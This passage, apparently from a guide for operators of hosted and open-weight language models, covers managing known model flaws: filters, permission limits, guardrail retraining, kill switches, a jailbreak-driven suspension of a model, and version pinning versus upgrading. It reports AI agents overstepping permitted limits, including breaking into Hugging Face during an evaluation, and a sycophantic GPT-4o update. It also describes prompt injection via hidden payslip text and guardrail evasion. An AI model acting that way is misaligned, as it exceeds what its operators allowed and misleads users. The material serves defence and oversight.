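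The bank cannot do even this, because only Anthropic holds the weights of claude-sonnet-4-6. It can change the text that goes in and comes out, the actions the model can take, who can use it, and whether it runs at all. These measures are worth having even when a model's training is good. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that, without other safeguards, nothing stops an attacker who gets past the training.

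### Measures around the model

The times in the table are rough, and they assume that the operator has staff available and can change its own application.

| Measure | What it can stop | Time to put in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | Known attacks and recognisably bad outputs | Minutes for a simple rule, a day or more for a trained classifier | Blocked harmless requests, computing and delay |
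| Narrower tool permissions | Harmful actions, whatever the model writes | Minutes to hours | Tasks the model can no longer finish |
| Human approval | Errors that a reviewer can see | Hours to days | Wages and waiting |
| Removing a feature | Every attack that needs the feature | Minutes, if it has its own switch | The feature |
| Limits on users or uses | Anonymous or repeated attacks, and risky uses | Hours | Customers turned away |
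| Fallback model | Flaws that the second model lacks | Minutes if already tested, weeks if not | Keeping a second model tested |
| Suspension | Any further harm from the model | Minutes | The whole service |

Filters are often the first choice because they leave the service running, and they now need less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with weapons of mass destruction, increased computing by about 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The newer system it describes first runs a check that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more. The newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chip design, cites an estimate by Anthropic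 that the extra computing is now about 1%.

If the bank's filter performed like these two systems, it would stop about 38 or 5 of every 10,000 letters. The real figure could be quite different, because the bank's filter would look for something else. For example, a filter meant to catch payslips with hidden instructions would turn away honest applicants if it rejected all hidden text, because scanning software adds invisible text to many documents to make them searchable. The bank could instead convert each page to a picture and have software read only the visible words. The software would misread some words, and an attacker could still try very small or pale print.

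Delay matters less for the bank's letters than for a chatbot's replies. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety check alongside the conversation to avoid keeping users waiting, so a user may see a bad answer before the check finishes. The bank posts its letters, so it has time for a slow check on each one. It could compare every letter with the three reasons on record and hold back any letter that omits one. That would also help with the uneven explanations, but a filter that checks one letter at a time can't detect a difference in tone between groups.

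Narrower permissions limit the damage even when the model has been completely fooled. For its refund agent, the furniture shop could add a rule in ordinary code that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order and never exceed the order's price. A thief with a working jailbreak could then get back only what they had paid. The rule would not stop a customer from getting a refund for an undamaged sofa. Honest customers whose cards have expired would also have to phone the shop.

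Human approval could catch some of the false claims. If 40 refunds a day exceed $50 and each takes three minutes to check, the shop needs two hours of staff time a day. The reviewer has to see the order and delivery records, because an attacker who controls the model can also influence its summary of the case. Approval adds very little protection if the reviewer has 400 cases and no power to refuse them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) warn in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that an approval step alone does not amount to responsible oversight.

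Limits on use work best against attacks that need many attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time will probably succeed within 100 attempts, but has only about a 5% chance of succeeding within five. The shop could therefore allow five refund conversations per account per day, though an attacker may open more accounts. An operator can also limit the tasks a model is used for. A company using the sentiment model with the country bias could keep it for sorting film reviews and forbid staff to use it on tenants' references.

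Sometimes the simplest option is to remove the feature. If the bank's model stops reading payslips and staff type in the figures instead, instructions written in a payslip can't reach the model. Removing a feature takes minutes only if the developers gave it a separate switch, so operators have good reason to ask for one before a problem arises.

A fallback model keeps the service running but may share the flaw, as all five models in the loan-letter study did. For a few days, a better fallback for the bank is a fixed template that lists the recorded reasons in standard wording. The letters would be dull, but no prompt injection could change them. The template also makes suspending the model less disruptive, since applicants would still receive their reasons on time.

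### How quickly a new safeguard can be trained

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers put less effort into building a safeguard that resists everything and more into blocking each new jailbreak soon after it appears. The researchers gave an LLM one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak and had it write up to 1,000 imitations per type. They then retrained a small input classifier on those imitations and on harmless requests.

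Across three models, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for the same types of jailbreak and 93.6% for altered variants. When the researchers retrained without the imitations, the average success rate was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, are all old by now, and the attacks came from a fixed collection rather than from people trying to beat the new classifier.

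Ming and colleagues supply newer evidence from a commercial product. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guardrail, which is a classifier that customers run alongside their own LLM. Its staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours updating the guardrail for each new threat. Since April 2026 a mostly automated process has taken 16 to 24 hours:

1. Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
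2. LLMs write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, in about five hours.
3. Another stage checks the examples and selects those that correct the current guardrail's errors, in about three hours.
4. The company trains the new guardrail in about six hours and tests it on old and new threats. Two of the six updates described in detail needed about eight more hours of training.

The harmless examples matter because a guardrail can flag harmless requests as well as miss harmful ones. The original version caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless requests on the subject. After the update, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. For role-play, the original caught 97% of the attacks but also flagged 67% of harmless requests. The update cut that to 1.7%.

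The process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Staff took over after it failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data. It handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot catch an attack that builds up over a long conversation. The researchers include Sangfor employees, and the team built most of the test sets itself, but the guardrail also improved on three published attacks that the team had not used in training.

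Sangfor measures its response time from when staff confirm a threat, which excludes the time taken to notice it. If nobody notices a jailbreak for three weeks, a safeguard that takes 16 hours to train arrives three weeks and 16 hours after the jailbreak appeared. An operator might save more time by learning of the jailbreak from outside research than by training the safeguard faster.

Training a guardrail on a new threat can also reduce its detection of old ones, and retraining it on everything is expensive, according to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). Sangfor nevertheless retrains its small model on all the accumulated examples each time. *LiSA* (2026) explores a cheaper method for operators that receive only occasional user reports, which is to organise the reports into reusable guidance for a guardrail that stays fixed. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) raised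 its detection score from 0.033 to 0.800, but only after processing about 90 attack prompts, which is more than most operators would want to receive first.

Fast updates suit flaws that do a little harm each time. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be enough on its own if a single output can cause substantial harm. The furniture shop can afford a few mistaken refunds while it waits for a new classifier. A company whose agent can make one very large bank transfer should limit the agent's permissions first.

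### What the proofs say about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev of NIST has argued that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the argument in May 2026. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument has four steps:

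1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one makes a longer one.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that every program printing them is longer than n.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about some prompt x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such an x, and print it.
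4. The search program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for everything else. If n is large, the program is shorter than n. It would then have printed a prompt that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction.

The checker can therefore never prove this true statement about any prompt. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and offers a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts.

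That conclusion seems to go further than the four steps justify. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without computing that length. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every jailbreak, so a proof that guardrails must fail also has to cover the harmless requests they should let through.

Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce any finite text and a guard that examines its outputs. They prove that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. If a policy is undecidable,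 any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

The theorem gives no minimum error rate, so a guardrail could in principle work well and make mistakes only on texts that hardly anyone would ever write. But it does mean that a supplier who promises to block all harmful code and no harmless code is promising too much. An operator should ask instead for measured error rates and a description of the traffic and attackers used in the test.

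The same paper gives a formal reason to prefer limits on actions. If a monitor checks each action before it happens and can stop it, the monitor can enforce a ban on named actions exactly. For example, the shop's code can check without error whether a refund exceeds the price of the order, however cleverly the attacker worded the request. This does not guarantee that the shop has banned the right actions.

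The practical advice holds even if the objection to Vassilev's proof is right, because jailbreaks keep appearing. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for building an attack, and that new rules make their work harder because old prompts may stop working. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. Its stated goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

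### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, all users of a widely used model lost access to it because of a dispute over one jailbreak. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to block help with hacking. The table combines Anthropic's account with the times reported in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

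| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have jailbroken the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring access by all foreign nationals |
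| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

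Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the bank was using for its letters. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

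Officials disagreed, telling Fox Business that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). They also objected to the company's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have been imposed if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

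At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency that runs export controls, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required. When Just Security analysed the order, the government had published neither its text nor the reasons for it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

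Many security specialists thought the order was a mistake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities to repair them. According to SC Media, more than 100 specialists signed an open letter arguing that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review and that other models could do the same. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned the motives for the order, citing the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

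The critics' technical case looks stronger on the public evidence, but that evidence is one-sided. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models and chose who saw the report. Moussouris seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it, so most of the letter's signatories were relying on other people's descriptions. The government's own assessment might or might not have contained an answer to the critics' case.

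Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This outcome partly supports both sides, because the technique could be blocked after all, but blocking it also disrupted legitimate programmers' work, as Moussouris had predicted.

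### What companies relying on Fable 5 faced

A company that built Fable 5 into its product on release day could use it for three days before losing it on a Friday night. A pin could not help, because it fixes which model the company uses but does not oblige anyone to keep that model running. The company could not have predicted the loss by checking the flaw carefully, either. The jailbreak was probably harmless for a company that used Fable 5 to summarise contracts, but that company still lost the model because of what other people might do with it.

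Some companies may have depended on Fable 5 without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to look for it in model aliases, routing rules, fallback settings and suppliers' products. An application that always adopts the newest model could have switched to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. The firm also suggested recording when access stopped and which model replaced it.

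Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute, but Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need to review their customer commitments, data rules and testing requirements before sending work to another model. A company that had done this review in advance could switch that night, but starting it on Monday might have taken up much of the 19-day suspension.

Since Fable 5's return, when the new classifier blocks a request to it, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A company that approved only Fable 5 could receive some answers from a model it had never tested. It needs to log which model answered each request and to rerun its tests with the classifier in place, especially if its customers write code.

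Fable 5 also came with the condition that Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, as the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Some operators could not accept this without a review. An operator that had promised its own customers immediate deletion would have to change the promise or use another model.

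### Open-weight models

No government order or provider's decision can switch off an open-weight model that an operator already has on its own machines. For the same reason, nobody can contain a serious flaw in such a model. In the Fable 5 dispute, the US government could remove a hosted model worldwide in an evening, but nobody could have withdrawn the copies of Kimi K2.7 already downloaded. When Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, other sites kept it and its derivatives.

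The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and a warning, and hope that operators see them. Attackers will keep the old version if it suits them. They can also remove any separate classifier and train away the model's refusals. The measures in this section therefore protect an operator's own application but do little about misuse elsewhere.

The operator can fine-tune the weights, which users of hosted models usually cannot do. To reduce the country bias in the sentiment model, the operator could train it on pairs of sentences that differ only in the country, with the same label for both. The training data should also include plenty of ordinary reviews. When Ming and colleagues trained their gambling safeguard only on examples that were difficult for the old version, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1.5% when they added some easy ones.

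Fine-tuning a small model like this might take a few hours of computing, but preparing the examples and repeating the approval tests could take weeks. The company then has a new version with its own file hash, which no outside researcher will test. Hiding country names in the input would be quicker, and easier to undo, but it would also remove them in the rare cases where they matter to the meaning.

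A free guardrail for an open-weight model may not recognise a new threat. Ming and colleagues tested eight open guardrails on gambling requests. The guardrails scored from 7 to 84 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Some of the low scores reflect poor handling of Chinese, so an operator should test a guardrail in its customers' languages before relying on it.

### Who can switch the system off

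Suppose a bank employee discovers on a Saturday that hidden text in a payslip has changed a letter written by the bank's letter system. Someone must be able to stop the system that day without first persuading the team that runs it. Amer and colleagues ask for accountable people who have the information, time and authority to suspend a system. The bank could give that authority to the duty manager on every shift, with Ana Silva of the model risk team and a deputy on call for advice.

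It should be easier to stop the system than to restart it. One person could switch it off on reasonable suspicion, while restarting it would require a successful test and approval from someone outside the letter team. If the stop turns out to be a mistake, the bank will have used template letters for a day or two. The bank should promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake, or a duty manager who suspects a problem at the weekend will wait until Monday to stop the system.

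The switch should be in the bank's own software, so that it works even if Anthropic does not respond. Staff should practise using it, perhaps twice a year, which would show whether the template letters still match the bank's current products and whether any forgotten application keeps calling the model.

### Keeping evidence and reviewing past outputs

Before trying to fix the problem, staff should stop the system and then save the payslip, the full prompt, the letter, the settings, the version identifier, the filters in use and the times. If they change the prompt or delete the payslip first, nobody may be able to work out what happened. Hashes of the saved files would later show whether anyone had altered them. The bank should not count on the provider's logs, which may be deleted after a fixed period, or on reproducing the attack once the provider has changed its safeguards. The saved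 files contain details of people's pay, so only the investigators should have access, and the bank should record when to delete them.

The review of past letters should go back to the day the model first read payslips, which may be months before anyone noticed the flaw. For this attack, the bank can search every stored payslip for hidden text that reads like an instruction, then check the letters that correspond to those payslips. Finding such text does not prove that the applicant meant harm, since somebody else may have prepared the file.

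The bank needs a different search to find the letters affected by the uneven explanations. Its test indicated that older applicants receive about 200 extra incomplete letters a year. If that group received 500 incomplete letters in total, the bank cannot tell which 200 would have been complete for a younger applicant. It should therefore correct all 500, as well as the incomplete letters to younger applicants.

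Software can find those letters by comparing each one with the reasons on record. False statements are harder to find, because somebody may have to read the letter beside the applicant's file. The bank could use a random sample to estimate how many people received a false statement, but it would identify only those in the sample. If the sample suggests more than a handful of serious errors, the bank has to check every letter in the period or write to everyone who might have received one.

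### Helping the people affected

The bank should send each person who received a wrong letter a correct one that says plainly what the first got wrong. It should restart the appeal period from the date of the new letter and offer to have a member of staff look at the application again. It should not require applicants to prove that the error harmed them before taking these steps, since most of them could not have known about it.

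A corrected letter will come too late for some applicants. Someone who never learned of a mistaken debt on file may have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank could reconsider the original application using the facts at the time and, if it would have approved the loan, pay the difference in interest. The bank will need a budget for these payments and a person with authority to spend it, or each case will go back and forth between departments.

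### When to close the case

The flaw is still in the weights after all this work, so the bank cannot close the case by declaring the model repaired. It can close the case when the following are true:

- The chosen measure works in every application that uses the version, including test systems and suppliers' products.
- The original attack and adapted versions of it fail, and ordinary payslips still produce correct letters.
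- Staff have finished the review of past letters and contacted the people affected.
- Someone outside the letter team has seen the evidence and agreed.

If the measure is only partly effective, the bank should keep the status "affected" in its record and name the remaining risk. It should also list what would reopen the case, such as a published way around the filter, a change of host, or a plan to let another application read payslips. Temporary measures also need an end date. Without one, the two people who started checking letters by hand in December may still be doing it in June, when no one remembers why.

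## Is it safer to keep a pinned version or move to a newer one?

Safeguards can contain a flaw in a model's weights but not remove it, so an operator may want to replace the version. The newer version will also have flaws, though, and the operator will know less about them. Keeping the pinned version is usually safer for the next few weeks if safeguards contain its known flaws. That becomes riskier as attackers learn more about the version. If the model runs on a hosted service, the provider will also eventually retire it.

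### The case for staying

The bank approved claude-sonnet-4-6 after testing it with its own prompt and records. It has since confirmed two flaws and added safeguards for both. If it switched to Claude Sonnet 5.5 tomorrow, none of those results would apply, and applicants would receive letters from a system the bank had not checked. FINOS recommends pinning because an unvetted version may perform worse or bring new biases and vulnerabilities, but it does not recommend avoiding upgrades indefinitely.

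Outsiders also know less about a new version. The study of loan letters appeared months after the bank had approved the model, so a company that always runs the newest release will rarely find a study of it. A known flaw is easier to manage than an unknown one. The bank can search payslips for hidden text only because it knows hidden text can alter a letter.

### The case for moving

Providers release training improvements in new versions, so an operator that stays on a pinned version doesn't get them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, resisted many of the prompt injections that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its permitted limits. OpenAI reports that, without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in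 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra with that incident in mind, so the gap could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Even so, a company that runs GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent with wide permissions has good reason to test the newer model soon.

Waiting also makes the eventual move harder, because an operator that skips four versions has to deal with four sets of changes at once, perhaps under a deadline. Some changes affect the software that calls the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that set a non-default "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. If the bank sets a low temperature to keep its letters consistent, it will need another way to do so on Sonnet 5.5.

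### What research on software libraries adds

Software developers have argued about pinning for much longer. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2018), Kula, German and colleagues examined more than 4,600 projects on GitHub and found that 81.5% still used outdated libraries. Of the developers they asked about a vulnerable library, 69% had not known about the vulnerability. Many old versions therefore stay in use because nobody is watching them, rather than by choice.

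*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated what projects using npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, would have installed on various past dates. As expected, pinning a project's direct dependencies left it with more outdated and vulnerable code. Surprisingly, it also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with many dependencies. This happened because of how npm chooses the versions of indirect dependencies, which a project's own pins do not set.

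Pinning a hosted model leaves a similar gap, because the provider can still change its router or classifiers. But the npm result itself does not apply to models, because a model's weights do not pull in other packages. The argument for updating promptly is also stronger for libraries, because their maintainers sometimes add a fix to older releases too, while an operator can seldom get a fixed model without other changes in its behaviour.

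### Versions that are better and worse at once

A newer version can improve in one respect and get worse in another. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 resisted an expert's biological jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3 did, but random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

A newer model can be harder to jailbreak and still let a successful attacker do more harm. GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports. An operator that moves to such a model should therefore keep restricting what the model can do.

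*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of differences between versions, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The June version answered 31% of harmful questions wrapped in a well-known jailbreak, down from 78%. But the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

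Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed this in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The March version usually guessed that a number was prime, while the June version usually guessed that it was not. The June version's programs failed largely because it put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had not checked whether the code inside was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the test and found a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

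The criticism is convincing about GPT-4's abilities, but software that ran the model's code directly would still have broken in June, even if the code itself was good. Operators that had pinned the March version, gpt-4-0314, avoided the problem, and OpenAI kept that version running until 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

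OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

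The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Willison (2025), a developer, had found OpenAI's first explanation thin but compared the fuller one to a good report on a service outage.

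The update went to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Developers using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API could instead choose a dated version. The newest general-purpose dated version was from November 2024, so none included the April changes. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest followed the model in ChatGPT, so applications that used it probably received both the update and the reversal within a few days.

The dated versions also lasted longer than chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on 17 February 2026, four days after it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI made no changes to the API when it announced the ChatGPT withdrawal (OpenAI, 2026), and two of the dated versions are due to run until 14 January 2027.

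This is strong evidence for pinning, but it also shows how an operator's own upgrade could go wrong. The bank might run a trial in which applicants prefer the new version's letters because they are warmer and more hopeful. If those letters also play down the reasons for refusal, the bank will not learn that from the applicants' ratings.

### How to make a controlled move

If the bank decides to try Sonnet 5.5, it should first run regression tests on both versions, using the same records and the current prompt. It should retest the old version because Anthropic may have changed the serving system since the spring, so the original results may no longer be a fair baseline. FINOS asks for tests of performance, bias, security and integration with other systems, and for trials by the people who will use the system.

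The tests should include every flaw in the bank's records, especially those found since the original approval:

- the payslip attack, both as first reported and in adapted forms
- matched letters that differ only in the applicant's age
- the record values suspected of triggering false statements
- payslips that are missing or unreadable, to see whether the model reports the problem

The bank should run the payslip attack with and without its filter. With the filter on, both versions might pass, and the bank would not learn whether Sonnet 5.5 is more resistant. It should also set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, or staff who want the upgrade may decide that a failure was unimportant.

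The next step is a trial on real work, usually a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version. If the bank writes 40,000 refusal letters a year, or about 770 a week, a 5% trial would cover about 38 letters a week. The bank would need about 300 letters, which would take nearly eight weeks, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an error that affects 1% of letters.

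A shadow run is faster. Sonnet 5.5 writes a letter for every case, but the bank sends only the old version's letters. Software and staff can compare 300 pairs of letters after about two working days. The bank pays for two models during the run, but no applicant receives an untested letter. The bank should still follow the shadow run with a canary release, because only real recipients can show whether people understand the new letters or complain more often.

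Somebody outside the letter team should then approve or refuse the move. That person should see the test results and any doubts the testers could not put into numbers, since OpenAI's testers had such doubts about GPT-4o and turned out to be right. If the new version does worse on one test, the approver should record why the bank accepts this and who will watch for the effects.

### When going back restores an older flaw

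Moving to a new version requires a way back to the old one, including the prompt, settings and filters that went with it. For example, if Sonnet 5.5 resists all the payslip attacks, the bank might switch off its payslip filter to save money. A month later, staff find that the new version leaves more reasons out of its letters, so they return to claude-sonnet-4-6. The payslip attack works again, and the filter is still off. If researchers have published the attack in the meantime, the bank is in more danger than before the upgrade.

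The bank can avoid this by keeping the filter until claude-sonnet-4-6 is no longer its fallback. Before going back, staff should also compare how severe the new and old flaws are. If both are serious, the template letters would be safer than either model for a few days.

OpenAI's rollback also restored a version with known weaknesses. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it planned further changes to training and system prompts in addition to the rollback.

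The old version also has to remain available. For older models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models, customers may lose access to a version if they go 15 days without using it during its retirement period, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. An operator there should keep sending the old version a few test requests. Databricks, another hosting platform, keeps access open only for customers that used the model in the 30 days before it announced the retirement.

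### How retirement dates limit the choice

An open-weight model on an operator's own machines has no retirement date, but every hosted version eventually gets one. The date depends on the host as well as the developer. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026. Bedrock will offer it until 8 April 2027, though the price may rise in January. Microsoft scheduled the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to retire on 1 October 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's date. Dates can also differ between services from the same company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asks why one Google service lists a date of 20 October 2026 for a model and another lists none.

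AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets out separate rules for newer models on Bedrock. Microsoft and Google Cloud publish their own terms for business customers. The table compares these with the main developers' rules.

| Service | Notice for a production model | After the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants, and less if safety requires it | The model stops answering standard requests |
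| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google Gemini API | Varies: recent announcements came from 0 to 29 days ahead | Google often sends requests to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Google announces a date after releasing the next stable version | Requests typically fail |
| AWS Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, as the model's page states | Requests fail |
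| Microsoft Foundry | Usually 18 months, as the date is set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments upgrade automatically unless the customer has turned this off |

Some smaller hosts give less notice. DigitalOcean allows 14 days, though it may adjust this for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Stated periods are not always reliable. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave the two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o the same three months' notice as GPT-4.1, without publishing a reason. OpenAI's recommended replacement can change too. In August, it advised users of gpt-5-2025-08-07 to move to gpt-5.6-sol, but by mid-November, less than four weeks before the shutdown, it was recommending gpt-6.1-sol. Operators sometimes get more time. Google Cloud extended one image model's life by more than five months, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform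 release notes*.

Google's automatic routing causes the most trouble for pinning, because a request for a pinned model can go to a different one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. That day it also announced that requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the names it calls stable, were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In September Google said it would keep serving its 2.5 models "until further notice". It gave notice for two of them on 2 November, and from 1 December it routed requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. On 15 December, Google will start routing requests for Gemini 4 Argon elsewhere, nine weeks after its release.

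Routing keeps an application running, which may suit the furniture shop's sofa chatbot. For the bank, it would be worse than an error message, because applicants would receive letters from an unapproved model and staff might not notice. FINOS wants contracts to rule out forced updates of production systems. Where a service reports which model answered, the operator's software should check the name and stop if that model isn't approved. On Foundry, the bank could choose the "NoAutoUpgrade" setting, which makes the deployment stop working at retirement instead of changing models.

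The bank may soon have to replace its pinned version. Anthropic says it will retire claude-sonnet-4-6 "not sooner than" 17 February 2027. Retirement could come later; Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in December 2026, although its earliest retirement date had passed in October. But Anthropic's notice for retiring Sonnet 4.5 was within a day of the minimum its rules allow, and the company could announce the retirement of claude-sonnet-4-6 as early as 19 December.

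Suppose the bank needs three weeks for regression tests, one for the shadow run, four for the canary release, and two for approval and corrections. That makes ten weeks, but the 60-day notice gives it only about eight and a half. If the bank waits for the notice, it will have to skip some of this work, so it should start in early December. Microsoft likewise advises customers to begin testing candidates as soon as a model enters the "Legacy" stage, before its retirement is imminent.

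Retirement dates also affect the choice. Claude Sonnet 5 could retire as early as 30 June 2027, and Sonnet 5.5 as early as 28 September 2027. Outsiders have had longer to study Sonnet 5, but if the bank chose that version, it might have to repeat the whole process three months sooner. It could move to Sonnet 5.5 and test Sonnet 5 as the fallback, since claude-sonnet-4-6 may soon be unavailable.

The bank should finish any investigation that depends on the old version before it is retired. Its larger test of false statements is due on 15 January. If that test is delayed past the retirement date, nobody at the bank will be able to reproduce the errors in letters that applicants have already received. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again one day, but the bank cannot rely on regaining access.

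### Deciding whether to move

In the table, an operator has to act once retirement is four months away, which allows an assumed ten weeks for a controlled move plus some time for delays. A safeguard counts as working only if it also stops adapted attacks or, for bias, brings the difference between groups below the limit the operator set in advance. The bank's safeguards would let it stay on the pinned version for now, but it should begin moving because that version may be retired in February.

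| Severity of the known flaw | Safeguard | Tests of the newer version | Time to retirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Working or not needed | Not yet run | More than 4 months | Stay, and test at the next planned review |
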